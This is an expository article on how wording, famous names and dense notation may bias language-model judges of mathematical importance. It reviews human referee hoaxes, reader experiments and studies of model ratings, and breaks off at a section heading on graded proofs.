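# Prestige vocabulary and name-dropping in language models' judgments of mathematical importance

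## What a judge of mathematical importance is asked, and how wording can mislead it

A model judge is a language model used to score or rank texts, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. In mathematics the text is usually a theorem, a conjecture or the abstract of a paper, and the question is how important or interesting it is. The answer can determine which conjecture an automated research system tries to prove next, which manuscript a specialist opens first, or where an open problem stands in a public ranking. But the judge works from the words on the page, and mathematicians can write the same theorem in very different words. A trivial result might score higher when its author calls it profound, connects it to a famous open problem, restates it in terms of fashionable objects or adds heavy notation. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests this on judgments of mathematical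 importance, so the evidence has to come from related work on human referees, model ratings of theorems, and reworded papers and answers.

### Why correctness does not settle importance

Mathematics has an unusually firm test of correctness. A proof assistant such as Lean, which checks formal proofs step by step, accepts any valid proof, whether the theorem is a landmark or trivial. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, points out that a machine could start from the axioms and list true statements one after another. Early researchers in automated reasoning used this procedure, which they called the "British Museum algorithm", as a baseline, and it yields almost nothing that anyone would call mathematics. On this view, pure mathematicians keep a small framework of concepts and results from which people can rebuild the rest, and a result is interesting if it belongs in that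 framework. Scientists who apply mathematics care more about what a result lets them model, compute or predict, so how interesting it is depends partly on who is judging.

Kit Yates, a mathematician at the University of Bath, gives an example in Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*. An AI system might prove that squaring any even number gives a multiple of four, then that squaring any multiple of three gives a multiple of nine, and continue in the same way with larger integers. These theorems are all true and different, but they all follow from the fact that if n = km, then n² = k²m².

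The difficulty of proving a result is a poor substitute for judging its importance. Some short statements take pages of routine calculation to prove, as Gangloff notes, while Euclid needed only a few lines to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Even solving a well-known problem is an imperfect sign of importance. Peter Woit's blog post *Slopocalypse* (2026) describes solved problems as a proxy, since mathematicians get credit for them but the field's real goal is new understanding. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of seven famous problems, makes a similar distinction in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). The update came after Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced, on November 20, 2026, a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The institute called the moment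 historic, but added that its prize rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

AI-written mathematics has made this kind of judgment much more urgent. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, to which it had posed roughly 4,000 problems. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, these were the results the company judged significant enough to publish. Readers still had many to sort through. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts near his specialism and found seven relevant. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to read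 the list of abstracts, which runs to about forty pages.

Careful human review is impractical for 722 manuscripts. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on ten unpublished research problems and recruited thirty expert referees to grade thirty-nine machine-written solutions. The referees gave most weight to correctness. At the same ratio, that many manuscripts would require more than 500 experts before anyone had ranked the results by importance. Abouzaid and colleagues consider discovering interesting conjectures at least as important as proving them, but they had no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure whether AI systems can do it.

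### What people ask the judge

Gangloff describes selection as the new bottleneck and observes that a language model usually decides whether a result is interesting. Developers phrase this question differently, and the phrasing determines what counts as a mistake. Gangloff gives a model a theorem from a library of Lean proofs and asks how significant working mathematicians would consider it. The model is therefore predicting people's judgments, and a researcher can compare its answer with what mathematicians have singled out, for instance by listing a theorem among the main results of a file.

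ProofAtlas' public ranking, *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), uses a broader version of the question. Language models from four families compare open problems in pairs, and a statistical model turns the comparisons into a ranking. The criteria are the significance of a resolution, centrality within the field, reach across fields, "scholarly and historical fame", broader recognition, and scientific or practical impact. ProofAtlas warns that the ranking is a model-based assessment, not an expert consensus. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger thezvi still uses it to convey the scale of the October release, counting 90 of the top 500 problems among those solved.

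ProofAtlas also computes uncertainty ranges for its ranks by resampling the comparisons 1,000 times. These ranges show how far a rank might move if the models had produced a somewhat different set of comparisons, but they cannot reveal a bias that all the models share. If every model favours a certain way of describing a problem, each resampled set will contain the same preference, and the range can stay narrow.

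Fame is a reasonable criterion for a list of this kind, because each entry is itself the problem whose fame affects the models' judgments. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which concerns the rational solutions of certain cubic equations, is famous. But when the abstract for a lemma mentions the conjecture, the fame still belongs to the conjecture, and the lemma may have nothing to do with it.

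Casual requests specify even less. Will Depue, quoted by thezvi, asked GPT 6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 to rank all the discoveries of the past three years. By Depue's count, 81% of the ranked discoveries came from that day's OpenAI release, while the share in Fable 5.1's top 100 was 59%. The lists alone don't show whether the models disagreed about the theorems or reacted differently to how people described them.

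### Content, presentation and prestige cues

The content of a mathematical text is the statement, its proof and its proved consequences. Presentation is everything in the text that can change while the content stays the same, such as the choice of words, the notation, the introduction and the problems the author mentions for context. A prestige cue is a word, name, object or piece of notation that readers associate with important mathematics and that adds nothing to the content.

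Let s(C, P) be the score that a judge gives to content C in presentation P. A judge that responded only to mathematical importance would give s(C, P₁) = s(C, P₂) for any two accurate presentations P₁ and P₂ of C. A perturbation test changes one feature of a text, holds the rest fixed and compares the scores.

Prestige cues come in four main kinds:

- Grand framing praises the result in general terms, as profound, far-reaching or the start of a new paradigm.
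- A link to a famous open problem places the result beside a well-known name without showing how one bears on the other. Suitable names include the Hodge conjecture, about the geometry of shapes that polynomial equations define, and P versus NP, the question whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.
- Fashionable objects are structures from prominent areas of current research, such as schemes and sheaves, which the author brings in where the result does not need them.
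- Heavy notation replaces ordinary words with symbols and technical terms, so that a simple statement takes training to read.

The Hodge conjecture, P versus NP and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture were still open in November 2026, according to Bellal's survey *Quand l’intelligence artificielle s'attaque aux sept énigmes mathématiques du millénaire* (2026).

A model could learn to follow such cues without anyone intending it. Papers on important problems name those problems, and many people who work on them use sheaves. In ordinary mathematical writing, such vocabulary is therefore some evidence of importance, and a model that learned from this writing could get many ratings right by relying on it. Relying on vocabulary fails when the wording varies independently of the theorem, as it does when an author oversells a result. This can happen on a large scale when one program writes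 both the conjecture and the argument for its significance.

Presentation sways human readers too, often for good reason. In *A Primer of Mathematical Writing*, Krantz (2016) recalls pairs of mathematicians of similar talent, one of whom won considerably more recognition by writing appealingly and readably. Krantz says people would read a proof of the Riemann hypothesis even if it were written abysmally, but they may give up on a more ordinary paper written that way within a few pages. Presentation thus matters most for ordinary results, which make up most of what a model judge has to sort. But the successful writers in these examples gained recognition by making their content easier to see, whereas prestige cues often obscure it.

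### One theorem in five wordings

A trivial theorem makes the distinction easy to check, because no one will think it has hidden depth. The table starts with a plain statement about even numbers, then gives two restatements and two sentences that an author might add to any of the three.

| Text | Prestige cue |
|---|---|
| The sum of two even integers is even. | None |
| The kernel of Z → Z/2Z is closed under addition. | Heavy notation |
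| The global sections of the ideal sheaf of Spec F₂ in Spec Z are closed under addition. | Fashionable objects |
| Added sentence: "This fundamental principle reveals a deep harmony in the structure of arithmetic." | Grand framing |
| Added sentence: "The result sheds new light on the parity conjecture for elliptic curves." | Link to a famous problem |

The plain statement has a one-line proof. Two even integers have the form 2m and 2n, and their sum is 2(m + n), which is even.

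In the version with a kernel, Z stands for the integers and Z/2Z for the arithmetic of remainders on division by 2, which has only two elements, 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. The arrow is the map that sends each integer to its remainder, so even numbers go to 0 and odd numbers go to 1. The kernel of a map is the set of elements it sends to 0, which here means the even integers. A set is closed under addition if the sum of any two members is also a member. The version with a kernel therefore means that the sum of two even integers is even, which is the original statement. The textbook justification, that every kernel is closed under addition, adds nothing here and is slightly circular, because defining addition in Z/2Z requires checking that remainders add consistently, and part of that check is that two even numbers have an even sum.

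The version with Spec comes from algebraic geometry, where mathematicians attach a geometric space, the spectrum, to a system of numbers. The points of Spec Z are the prime numbers together with one extra "generic" point. Each integer acts as a function on this space, and its value at a prime p is its remainder on division by p. F₂ is another name for the two-element system Z/2Z, and Spec F₂ is a single point, which sits inside Spec Z as the prime 2. The ideal sheaf of that point, written I below, consists of the functions that vanish there, and its global sections are those that exist on the whole space. A function on the whole of Spec Z is just an integer, and it vanishes at 2 exactly when it is even. Hence

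Γ(Spec Z, I) = ker(Z → Z/2Z) = {…, −4, −2, 0, 2, 4, …},

where Γ stands for global sections and ker for the kernel. Closure under addition now means that if two functions vanish at a point, so does their sum. That is a pleasant picture of the same fact.

The sentence about deep harmony contains nothing to prove or refute, and an editor could delete it without changing the theorem. The sentence about the parity conjecture looks more substantial, but the theorem does not determine the parity of any elliptic curve's rank. An elliptic curve is a cubic equation such as y² = x³ − x + 1, and its rank is the number of independent rational solutions, not counting those that generate only finitely many others. The parity conjecture predicts whether the rank is even or odd from a sign, +1 or −1, that number theorists attach to the curve. It would follow from the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture.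 The theorem's only connection to the parity conjecture is that ranks are whole numbers, so anyone who studies their parity will eventually add two even numbers.

If a prompt asks about importance and the scores for these texts differ by more than random variation, the judge is responding to presentation. However, a small change to the example can add mathematical content. "The kernel of every group homomorphism is closed under the group operation" covers the even integers, the multiples of three and infinitely many other cases, so it is a stronger theorem, though still elementary. Gangloff also observes that a reformulation can be very valuable without adding a new fact, if it shortens many proofs. An author who claims such value can show the shorter proofs, but the restatements in the table come with none.

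### When a link to a famous problem is content

Sometimes a link to a famous problem is the most important thing about a result. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive integers when n is greater than 2. The modularity conjecture, as mathematicians knew it in the 1980s, seemed unrelated. It said that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular, which means roughly that the numbers of solutions of its equation modulo the primes match the coefficients of a modular form, a highly symmetric function from complex analysis.

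Ken Ribet proved in 1986 that the two were connected. Older results had reduced Fermat's problem to prime exponents p of at least 5. Gerhard Frey had proposed looking at the elliptic curve

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ)

for a supposed solution aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ, and had suggested that such a curve would be too strange to be modular. Jean-Pierre Serre worked out what remained to be proved, and Ribet proved it. If Frey's curve were modular, there would also have to be a modular form of a very restricted type (a cusp form of weight 2 and level 2), and no such form exists apart from zero. A counterexample to Fermat would therefore produce an elliptic curve that is not modular. Equivalently, if all elliptic curves are modular, Fermat's Last Theorem is true. Andrew Wiles, partly in joint work with Richard Taylor, later proved enough of the modularity conjecture to finish the argument.

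Ribet's theorem gave mathematicians a new reason to care about modularity, so a judge that learned of the theorem would be right to raise its score for the modularity conjecture. Deleting every famous name from a text before judging it would lose this information. The judge needs a rule to distinguish such a link from the sentence about the parity conjecture. A link counts as content when the text proves an implication or states a precise route from the result to the problem.

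A theorem that already has a proof usually matters to an open problem as part of a route to solving it. If a proved theorem T implied the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture outright, the conjecture would be proved too. A genuine link between T and an open problem C therefore tends to have the form "T together with H implies C", where H is what remains to be proved. H must also leave less to prove than C did. Otherwise the theorem about even integers would qualify, since together with the parity conjecture it implies the parity conjecture. The implication must also run towards the open problem. The even-integers theorem follows from the Hodge conjecture, as it does from any assumption, but this doesn't help anyone prove the Hodge conjecture.

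Descriptions of the October release fall on both sides of the rule. The release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and thezvi reproduces AI-made summaries that call the conjecture "adjacent" to P versus NP. The conjecture implies that, unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can improve on the best known guarantee for certain approximation problems, such as splitting a network into two parts with as many connections as possible between them. Stating that implication is content, but the word "adjacent" only alludes to it and is a cue, because an author could attach the word just as easily to a worthless result. thezvi describes another result from the release, a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis, more concretely, listing consequences that include a fast way to compute square roots modulo a prime without random choices and a much better estimate of the number of primes below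 a given bound. A reader could see from these consequences why the result matters even if the name Riemann were removed.

The importance of a link to a famous problem can also change while the wording stays the same. Bellal notes that mathematicians had proved thousands of theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Since the hypothesis was proved in November 2026, those theorems hold without the assumption, and the phrase "assuming the Riemann hypothesis" no longer marks a gap. However, a new paper presented as progress towards proving the hypothesis now needs some other reason for attention, such as a proof that people can understand. A model whose training data ended before November 2026 would interpret both phrases as if the problem were still open, unless its prompt mentioned the proof.

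## Human referees and readers faced with impressive but empty mathematics

People misjudged impressive but empty mathematics long before language models were used to rank theorems. Their judgments are the baseline for a model judge, which usually stands in for a human reader. The model's miscalibration is the difference between how often it prefers an altered text and how often people do.

### The Mathgen papers

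Nate Eldredge's *Mathgen* is a program that writes random mathematics papers, complete with theorems, proofs and references. It is an offshoot of SCIgen, which does the same for computer science. Mathgen starts from the outline of a paper and fills in the blanks using a handwritten context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing blanks with text. The inserted text can contain further blanks, which the program fills until none are left. A template might read "We show that [symbol] is [property] and [property]". Some blanks take technical terms, and others take surnames from a list of famous mathematicians. The sentences are grammatical but need not have anything to do with each other, because the rule for a blank ignores the surrounding text. Eldredge says the program has only "a handful of sentence templates", yet thinks its style is not far from that of many published papers.

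On August 3, 2012, a paper generated by Mathgen, "Independent, Negative, Canonically Turing Arrows of Equations and Problems in Applied Formal PDE", was submitted to the journal *Advances in Pure Mathematics* under the name of Marcie Rathke, of the fictitious University of Southern North Dakota at Hoople. According to That's Mathematics' *Mathgen paper accepted!*, the journal accepted it ten days later, subject to revisions. In the abstract, an undefined object D′ is "stochastically orthogonal and trivially affine", and some functions are "compactly Erdős". The abstract ends, "This could shed important light on a conjecture of Conway-d'Alembert." No such conjecture exists, and Conway and d'Alembert lived two centuries apart. Like the added sentence about the parity conjecture, this sentence names a problem without stating any connection to it.

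The referee noticed much of what was wrong. The report had five points:

- The abstract did not convey the main idea.
- The paper contained many expressions and pieces of notation that the author never explained.
- Theorem 2.4, among the main results, needed a proof.
- Propositions 3.3 and 3.4 needed more detailed proofs. The existing ones read, in full, "This is obvious" and "This is clear".
- The formatting did not follow the journal's requirements.

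The referee found undefined notation and a missing proof, which are good grounds to reject a paper, but treated them as things to tidy up. The paper never appeared in the journal, mainly because of academic integrity and partly because of the $500 publication fee, according to Harvey Mudd College's *Alumnus Spoofs Math Journal With Computer-Generated Paper*.

A second referee was far more enthusiastic. Stefan Friedl of the University of Cologne submitted another Mathgen paper, "On the uniqueness of prime, Jacobi functors", to the *Journal of Algebra and Number Theory Academia*. In the report, reproduced in That's Mathematics' *Another Mathgen paper accepted*, the referee called the results "original, new and interesting", said they might trigger further research, praised the writing, and recommended acceptance without changes. The referee had judged a text with no mathematical content to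 be mathematically interesting. The journal charged authors $20 a page and was indexed by Zentralblatt, a respected review database.

Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracting five papers because of clear evidence* (2021) reports that IOP Publishing withdrew five computer-generated papers published between 2018 and 2020 in a conference series on earth and environmental science. IOP's initial findings were that SCIgen had generated some of them and Mathgen the others. The five included "Newton Categories for a Solvable Element" and a paper on "singular topoi", an odd subject for an environmental science series. At the time of the report, IOP was still investigating how the papers had passed peer review.

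### Why the hoaxes give no error rate

These cases show that a referee can approve meaningless mathematics. To measure how often this happens, a researcher would have to send nonsense papers to a representative set of journals and count both acceptances and rejections. Eldredge instead searched his spam folder for the journal with the most impressive-sounding title, as he told Harvey Mudd College. A journal that solicits papers by spam and charges for publication has a financial reason to accept whatever it receives. The press also rarely covers hoaxes that were rejected.

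Counting the nonsense already in print doesn't solve the problem either. *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* describes a search that found 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers, and estimates their frequency at 75 per million papers in information and computing sciences. But the error rate of referees is

accepted nonsense papers ÷ submitted nonsense papers,

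and nobody knows the number of submissions. If authors had submitted 100 SCIgen papers for every million papers published, referees would have accepted 75% of them. With 10,000 submissions, the figure would be 0.75%.

The hoaxes also lack a comparison, since nobody sent the same journals an equally empty paper in plain language. The technical vocabulary may have impressed the referees, or it may have played no part because they barely read the papers.

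### Eriksson's nonsense equation

In the same year as the first hoax, Kimmo Eriksson published a controlled experiment, *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012). He had moved from pure mathematics to interdisciplinary work in social science, where he often found mathematics that seemed meant to make a paper look more impressive. He recruited 200 American adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All reported having a postgraduate degree (a master's for 88%, a PhD for the rest) and experience reading research reports.

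Each participant read two real abstracts from well-regarded journals and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food sharing among the Meriam, a foraging people of the Torres Strait, and the other about how a criminal record affects black and white job seekers. To one of the two, chosen at random, Eriksson added a final sentence saying that a mathematical model had been developed to describe "sequential effects". The model, as Eriksson printed it, was

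T_PP = T₀ − f T₀ d_f² − f T_P d_f.

The equation came from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything that the symbols could stand for.

Eriksson's measure was the rating of the abstract with the equation minus the rating of the one without it. Suppose readers would give the plain abstracts average ratings of a and b, and the equation adds e points to either. Half the participants then produce an average difference of a + e − b, and the other half b + e − a. The mean of these is e, so a difference in quality between the two studies doesn't affect the result.

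| Field of degree | Participants | Mean advantage of the equation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The intervals follow from the means and standard deviations that Eriksson reports. They show that the equation raised ratings among people with degrees in the humanities, social science and fields such as education. For mathematics, science and technology, the best estimate of the effect is slightly below zero, though a benefit of two or three points remains possible. The medical group is too small to support a conclusion. General experience of research did not help, since participants who had read more than 100 reports were at least as susceptible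 as those who had read between 10 and 100.

Whether a model looks biased therefore depends on which people it is compared with. A model that gave the altered abstracts five extra points would look ordinary compared with the whole sample, but biased compared with the people with technical degrees.

Eriksson suspected that the other groups lacked the mathematical skill to evaluate the equation, but the experiment did not test this explanation. The groups may have differed in other ways, and the technical group combined mathematicians with scientists and engineers. The added sentence also made the abstract longer and announced extra work, and Eriksson included no control sentence in ordinary words, so some of the effect may have had nothing to do with mathematics. Participants also rated how important and interesting the research was, which would be closer to what a model judge is asked, but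 the published analysis covers only overall quality.

### Replications and a parallel from neuroscience

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. The closest attempt is an unpublished experiment that Pablo Zamith, then a doctoral student in sociology, ran in 2016–2017 with more than 600 master's students at the Toulouse School of Economics. Zamith's former supervisor, Olivier Godechot, later reconstructed the results from a few surviving slides. Adding a mathematical-looking diagram to an economic statement raised students' agreement with it by 13% of a standard deviation. The effect is small, and agreeing with a statement is different from rating research. Still, economics students have considerable mathematical training, so the result suggests that such training may not give complete protection.

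Researchers have studied irrelevant neuroscience much more extensively. In a 2008 experiment that Eriksson cites, Deena Weisberg and colleagues added superfluous remarks about the brain to explanations of psychological findings. The remarks made bad explanations more satisfying to novices and to students in a neuroscience class, but not to neuroscience experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when the remarks were included. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, tested 430 participants at six levels of expertise and also found that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among less expert readers. However, in their separate classroom experiment with 887 biology and biochemistry students, good explanations scored lower with the neuroscience (0.28) than without it (0.83),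 on a scale from −2 to 2.

Väth and colleagues summarise an earlier meta-analysis of 60 experiments, which found a mild effect among laypeople. They also cite several studies that ruled out the greater length of the altered explanations as the cause. These findings make Eriksson's result more believable, since it fits a pattern of readers rewarding technical material they cannot evaluate. But recognising that brain circuitry is irrelevant to a psychological explanation is a different skill from recognising that a sheaf is unnecessary in a theorem about even numbers.

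### Mathiness

Eriksson's equation meant nothing in its new setting, but published research more often contains meaningful mathematics that does not support the paper's claims. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) used "mathiness" for mathematics that "obfuscates or impresses rather than clarifies". They took the term from the economist Paul Romer, who had applied it to mixtures of words and symbols that leave room for slippage between verbal and mathematical statements.

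One form is the spurious theorem, which makes experimental results seem more authoritative without supporting them. Lipton and Steinhardt's example comes from the paper that introduced Adam, a procedure for adjusting a neural network's parameters during training. The paper included a theorem that Adam converges on convex problems, where any local minimum is also a global one. But the paper applied Adam mainly to non-convex problems, so the theorem was perhaps unnecessary, and later work showed that its proof was wrong. Steinhardt also cites his own discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains", which had limited relevance to the algorithm he was proposing.

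Other papers mention a well-known theorem in passing. For example, researchers often cite the "no free lunch" theorem to justify methods without guarantees, although the theorem does not rule out methods with guarantees. The author can fix this, like a vague link to a famous problem, by stating what the theorem implies.

Mathiness is harder to catch than Mathgen's output. A careful reader or a proof assistant can define every symbol in a spurious theorem and verify its proof without checking whether the theorem bears on the paper's main claim. Lipton and Steinhardt recommend that authors ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or to get a system to work.

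Lipton and Steinhardt offer little evidence that reviewers reward mathiness. Lipton recalls an experienced postdoctoral researcher advising him to add equations to a paper, because equations tend to convince reviewers of its technical depth even when they are hard to decipher. He and Steinhardt also suggest that spurious theorems fool inexperienced reviewers more easily, but they present this as speculation and did not measure it.

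### What expertise protects against

Experts seem to be best protected when they can check the suspicious element themselves. Three experiments with professional mathematicians show how quickly this protection weakens. In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos asked participants to rate how persuasive they found an argument, from 0 to 100. The argument was the same for everyone, but only some participants saw the name of its author or source.

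The first experiment involved 190 research-active mathematicians. An informal argument that the digits of π contain a million sevens in a row received an average rating of 35.8 without a name and 45.9 with the name of the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers. J. E. Littlewood's name raised the average for a proof by picture from 36.1 to 53.4. But a formal proof by induction scored about the same whether or not readers knew it came from a textbook (80.3 and 82.2). The second experiment used a harder formal proof by George Pólya, a much more famous source, and the average was 78.7 with and without his name. The effects on the two informal arguments reappeared in both later experiments.

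Inglis and Mejia-Ramos conclude that authority influences readers only where they are still uncertain after reading an argument. Relying on authority can be reasonable, since Gowers would probably know of any strong evidence against the claim about π. Their model also predicts that authority has more influence when an argument is very hard or the reader does not want to make the effort, but they did not test this.

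Impressive but empty mathematics can sway judgments of importance more easily than judgments of correctness, because no proof settles importance and someone sorting hundreds of abstracts has little time to assess it. Judgments of beauty are similarly open, and Inglis and Aberdein, in *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*, found experimentally that mathematicians' aesthetic judgments of proofs tend to conform to those of others. They also cite a 1990 survey in which 68 readers of *The Mathematical Intelligencer* rated the beauty of 24 theorems and showed little consensus. A human baseline for importance would therefore need many mathematicians rating independently.

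Expertise also does not reliably protect against padding that is easy to understand. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) reports a randomised trial in which reviewers and the meta-reviewers who oversee them evaluated reviews of research papers. Reviews that the experimenters had lengthened without adding anything useful scored 4.29 on average, against 3.73 for the originals.

Of the four kinds of prestige cue, heavy notation has the best human evidence, because Eriksson changed it while holding the rest of the abstract fixed. However, the abstracts came from social science and anthropology. The functors and topoi in the Mathgen papers are fashionable objects, and the Conway–d'Alembert sentence links the work to a supposedly important problem, but there are no plainer versions to compare them with, so whether either helped is unknown. The experiments with Gowers and Littlewood isolated the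 effect of famous names, though the names were credited with an argument rather than attached to a problem. None of this work tests grand framing. Readers need no technical training to understand a sentence that calls a theorem profound, so the skill that seems to have protected Eriksson's technical group may not help much against it.

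## Apparent difficulty and dense notation in model ratings

Notation can impress readers by making a text look difficult, which may be why Eriksson's irrelevant equation impressed people who could not evaluate it. A model judge could make a similar mistake if it treats notation as a sign of difficulty and difficulty as a sign of interest. Two studies have compared model and human ratings of the same mathematical texts, one for interest and difficulty and the other for the correctness of proofs. Neither added prestige cues while holding the content fixed, so they show which features correlate with high ratings, but not which ones cause them.

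### How people and models rated contest problems

Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, recruited 63 people with some college mathematics through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person rated ten problems for interest and difficulty, from 0 to 100, after thinking about each one for at least a minute. Eight of the 18 problems in the full set came from American school contests, and the researchers wrote a variant of each, for example with larger numbers or one fewer step. Participants saw one version of each contest problem and two controls, a demanding system of equations and the question "What is 28 + 13?". The researchers excluded anyone who rated that sum above 90 for interest.

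Twelve language models received nearly the same instructions and answered 20 times per problem. The researchers averaged each model's interest ratings by problem and calculated R², the share of the variation in the human averages that a linear fit to the model's averages explains. R² ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78, and Mistral's models agreed best with people. When the researchers repeatedly split the human ratings at random into two halves, the R² between the halves' averages was 0.72, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.87. The best models therefore predicted people's average interest about as well as half of the participants predicted the other half.

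Some of this agreement is easy, since almost any rater will find 28 + 13 less interesting than a contest problem. The agreement also did not carry over to mathematics written by models. In a follow-up, 30 new participants rated 24 problems in two batches, and the best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.336 with theirs (R² = 0.11), which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A judge in an automated research system mostly sees machine-written mathematics, so the lower figure may be more relevant.

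The models also failed to reproduce the variety of human opinion. Mishra and colleagues measured this with the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points by which ratings must move to turn one distribution into another. Two random halves of the human ratings were 9.5 points apart, while the distance between people and models ranged from 12.4 points for Mistral 7B to 21.9 for OpenAI's o3. A model that rates everything too high also gets a large distance, so a large distance alone doesn't show that a model's ratings vary too little. A separate questionnaire gives clearer evidence of this. The researchers asked each model 50 times how important various criteria are for making a problem interesting, and most models chose only one or two of the available answers for each criterion, while people used the full range.

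Asking one model many times is therefore a poor substitute for asking many people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a study of essay grading, found that averaging repeated calls made a model's scores more stable but not more accurate. Combining models can help if they differ enough. A pool of three Mistral models and o3 came within 9.1 points of the human distribution, but GPT-5 and o3 together remained 20.6 points away.

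### The link between interest and difficulty

Difficulty ratings usually predicted interest ratings much better for models than for people. Mishra and colleagues calculated R² between each participant's two sets of ratings and found a mean of 0.47. The table compares that mean with the values for eight of the models at the more random of the two sampling settings.

| Rater | R² between interest and difficulty |
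|---|---|
| Individual people (mean) | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.41 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 0.86 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.90 |
| Qwen 235B Thinking | 0.90 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.93 |
| o3 | 0.96 |

The other four models fall between 0.86 and 0.89. Mishra and colleagues class the four with values of at least 0.90 as reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. For o3, difficulty ratings explain 96% of the variation in interest ratings, so the two ratings carry almost the same information on these problems.

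People varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.32 around the mean. Squaring a correlation removes its sign, so a participant who consistently found hard problems boring would also have a high R². The human mean may therefore overstate how strongly people prefer difficult problems.

The second group consisted of 48 participants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Each rated four past or proposed Olympiad problems and selected reasons for their ratings. The three most common reasons for finding a problem interesting were that its statement was simple and elegant, that its solution needed no sophisticated techniques or theorems, and that its solution was elegant. Most problems received only one or two ratings, too few to compare people with models on individual problems.

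These answers are consistent with a preference for hard problems, since a short statement can take great ingenuity to prove and Olympiad problems are hard despite having elementary solutions. Competitors may value elementary methods more than research mathematicians do, because they train for a contest that rewards such methods. But a judge that gave extra credit for technical language would contradict the reasons these participants gave most often.

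Human comparisons of proofs show a similar preference. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026), three of the paper's authors and one outside annotator compared pairs of solutions to the same problem. They tended to find the solution that needed less calculation more elegant (r = 0.51). They also tended to find the one that was easier to follow more insightful, but this correlation was weak (r = 0.28).

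### Why the gap may be smaller than it looks

The contrast between 0.47 and 0.9 partly reflects how the researchers measured it. Each participant rated a problem once, while the models answered 20 times, and the paper's main comparisons average those answers. If the table's figures also use these averages, much of the random variation has been removed from the models' ratings but none from the individual people's.

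Random variation can lower R² a great deal. Suppose a person's underlying views of interest and difficulty have an R² of 0.9, but only 70% of the variation in each set of ratings reflects those views. If the rest is independent noise, the observed R² will be about

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.44,

which is close to the human mean. The noise may not be independent, since someone in a good mood might raise both ratings, and that would push R² up. A fairer comparison would use the average human ratings of interest and difficulty for each problem, although averaging across people also hides differences in taste.

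Noise may also explain Mistral 7B's human-looking result. Its R² fell from 0.61 to 0.41 when the researchers made its answers more random, while no other model's R² changed by more than 0.04. Erratic answers can produce a low R² even if the model has no separate idea of what makes a problem interesting.

The control problems, by contrast, raise R². If eight problems had ratings that varied around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, with no relationship between interest and difficulty, adding one problem rated 5 on both scales and another rated 95 on both would raise R² from 0 to about 0.70. People and models both rated the controls, so this doesn't explain the gap between them. But an R² of 0.9 on this set may not hold for a list of research theorems without a trivial sum at the low end.

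The prompt may also have strengthened the link, because it asked for interest and difficulty in the same answer. Sunkavalli had 12 models score 2,377 student essays and found a halo effect, in which sub-scores from a single call reflected a common impression. Requesting each sub-score separately halved the effect. However, Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that it was larger in models than in trained human raters, and Mishra and colleagues' participants also rated interest and difficulty together.

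A model's difficulty labels can agree closely with its other labels and still barely predict which questions students get wrong. An and Wang (2026), in *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty*, used two models to write 378 multiple-choice questions for data science courses. The models labelled each question as easy, medium or hard and also classified the kind of thinking it required, from recall to analysis. The two labels had a rank correlation of 0.90, but across the 311 questions that students answered, the difficulty label had a correlation of only 0.06 with the share of wrong answers. The models tended to give harder labels to longer questions and to those with longer answer options, but students did slightly better on questions with longer options.

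This is limited evidence about model judges because nobody gave a wrong answer on about 70% of the questions, which left little variation for any label to predict. The models also wrote the questions on request, so the extra length may show how they write a "hard" question rather than how they would rate someone else's. Still, the difficulty a model states can differ from the information it holds about difficulty. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) describes experiments that recovered human difficulty ratings from models' internal activations much more successfully than they recovered model-produced ratings.

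### Dense notation in graded proofs

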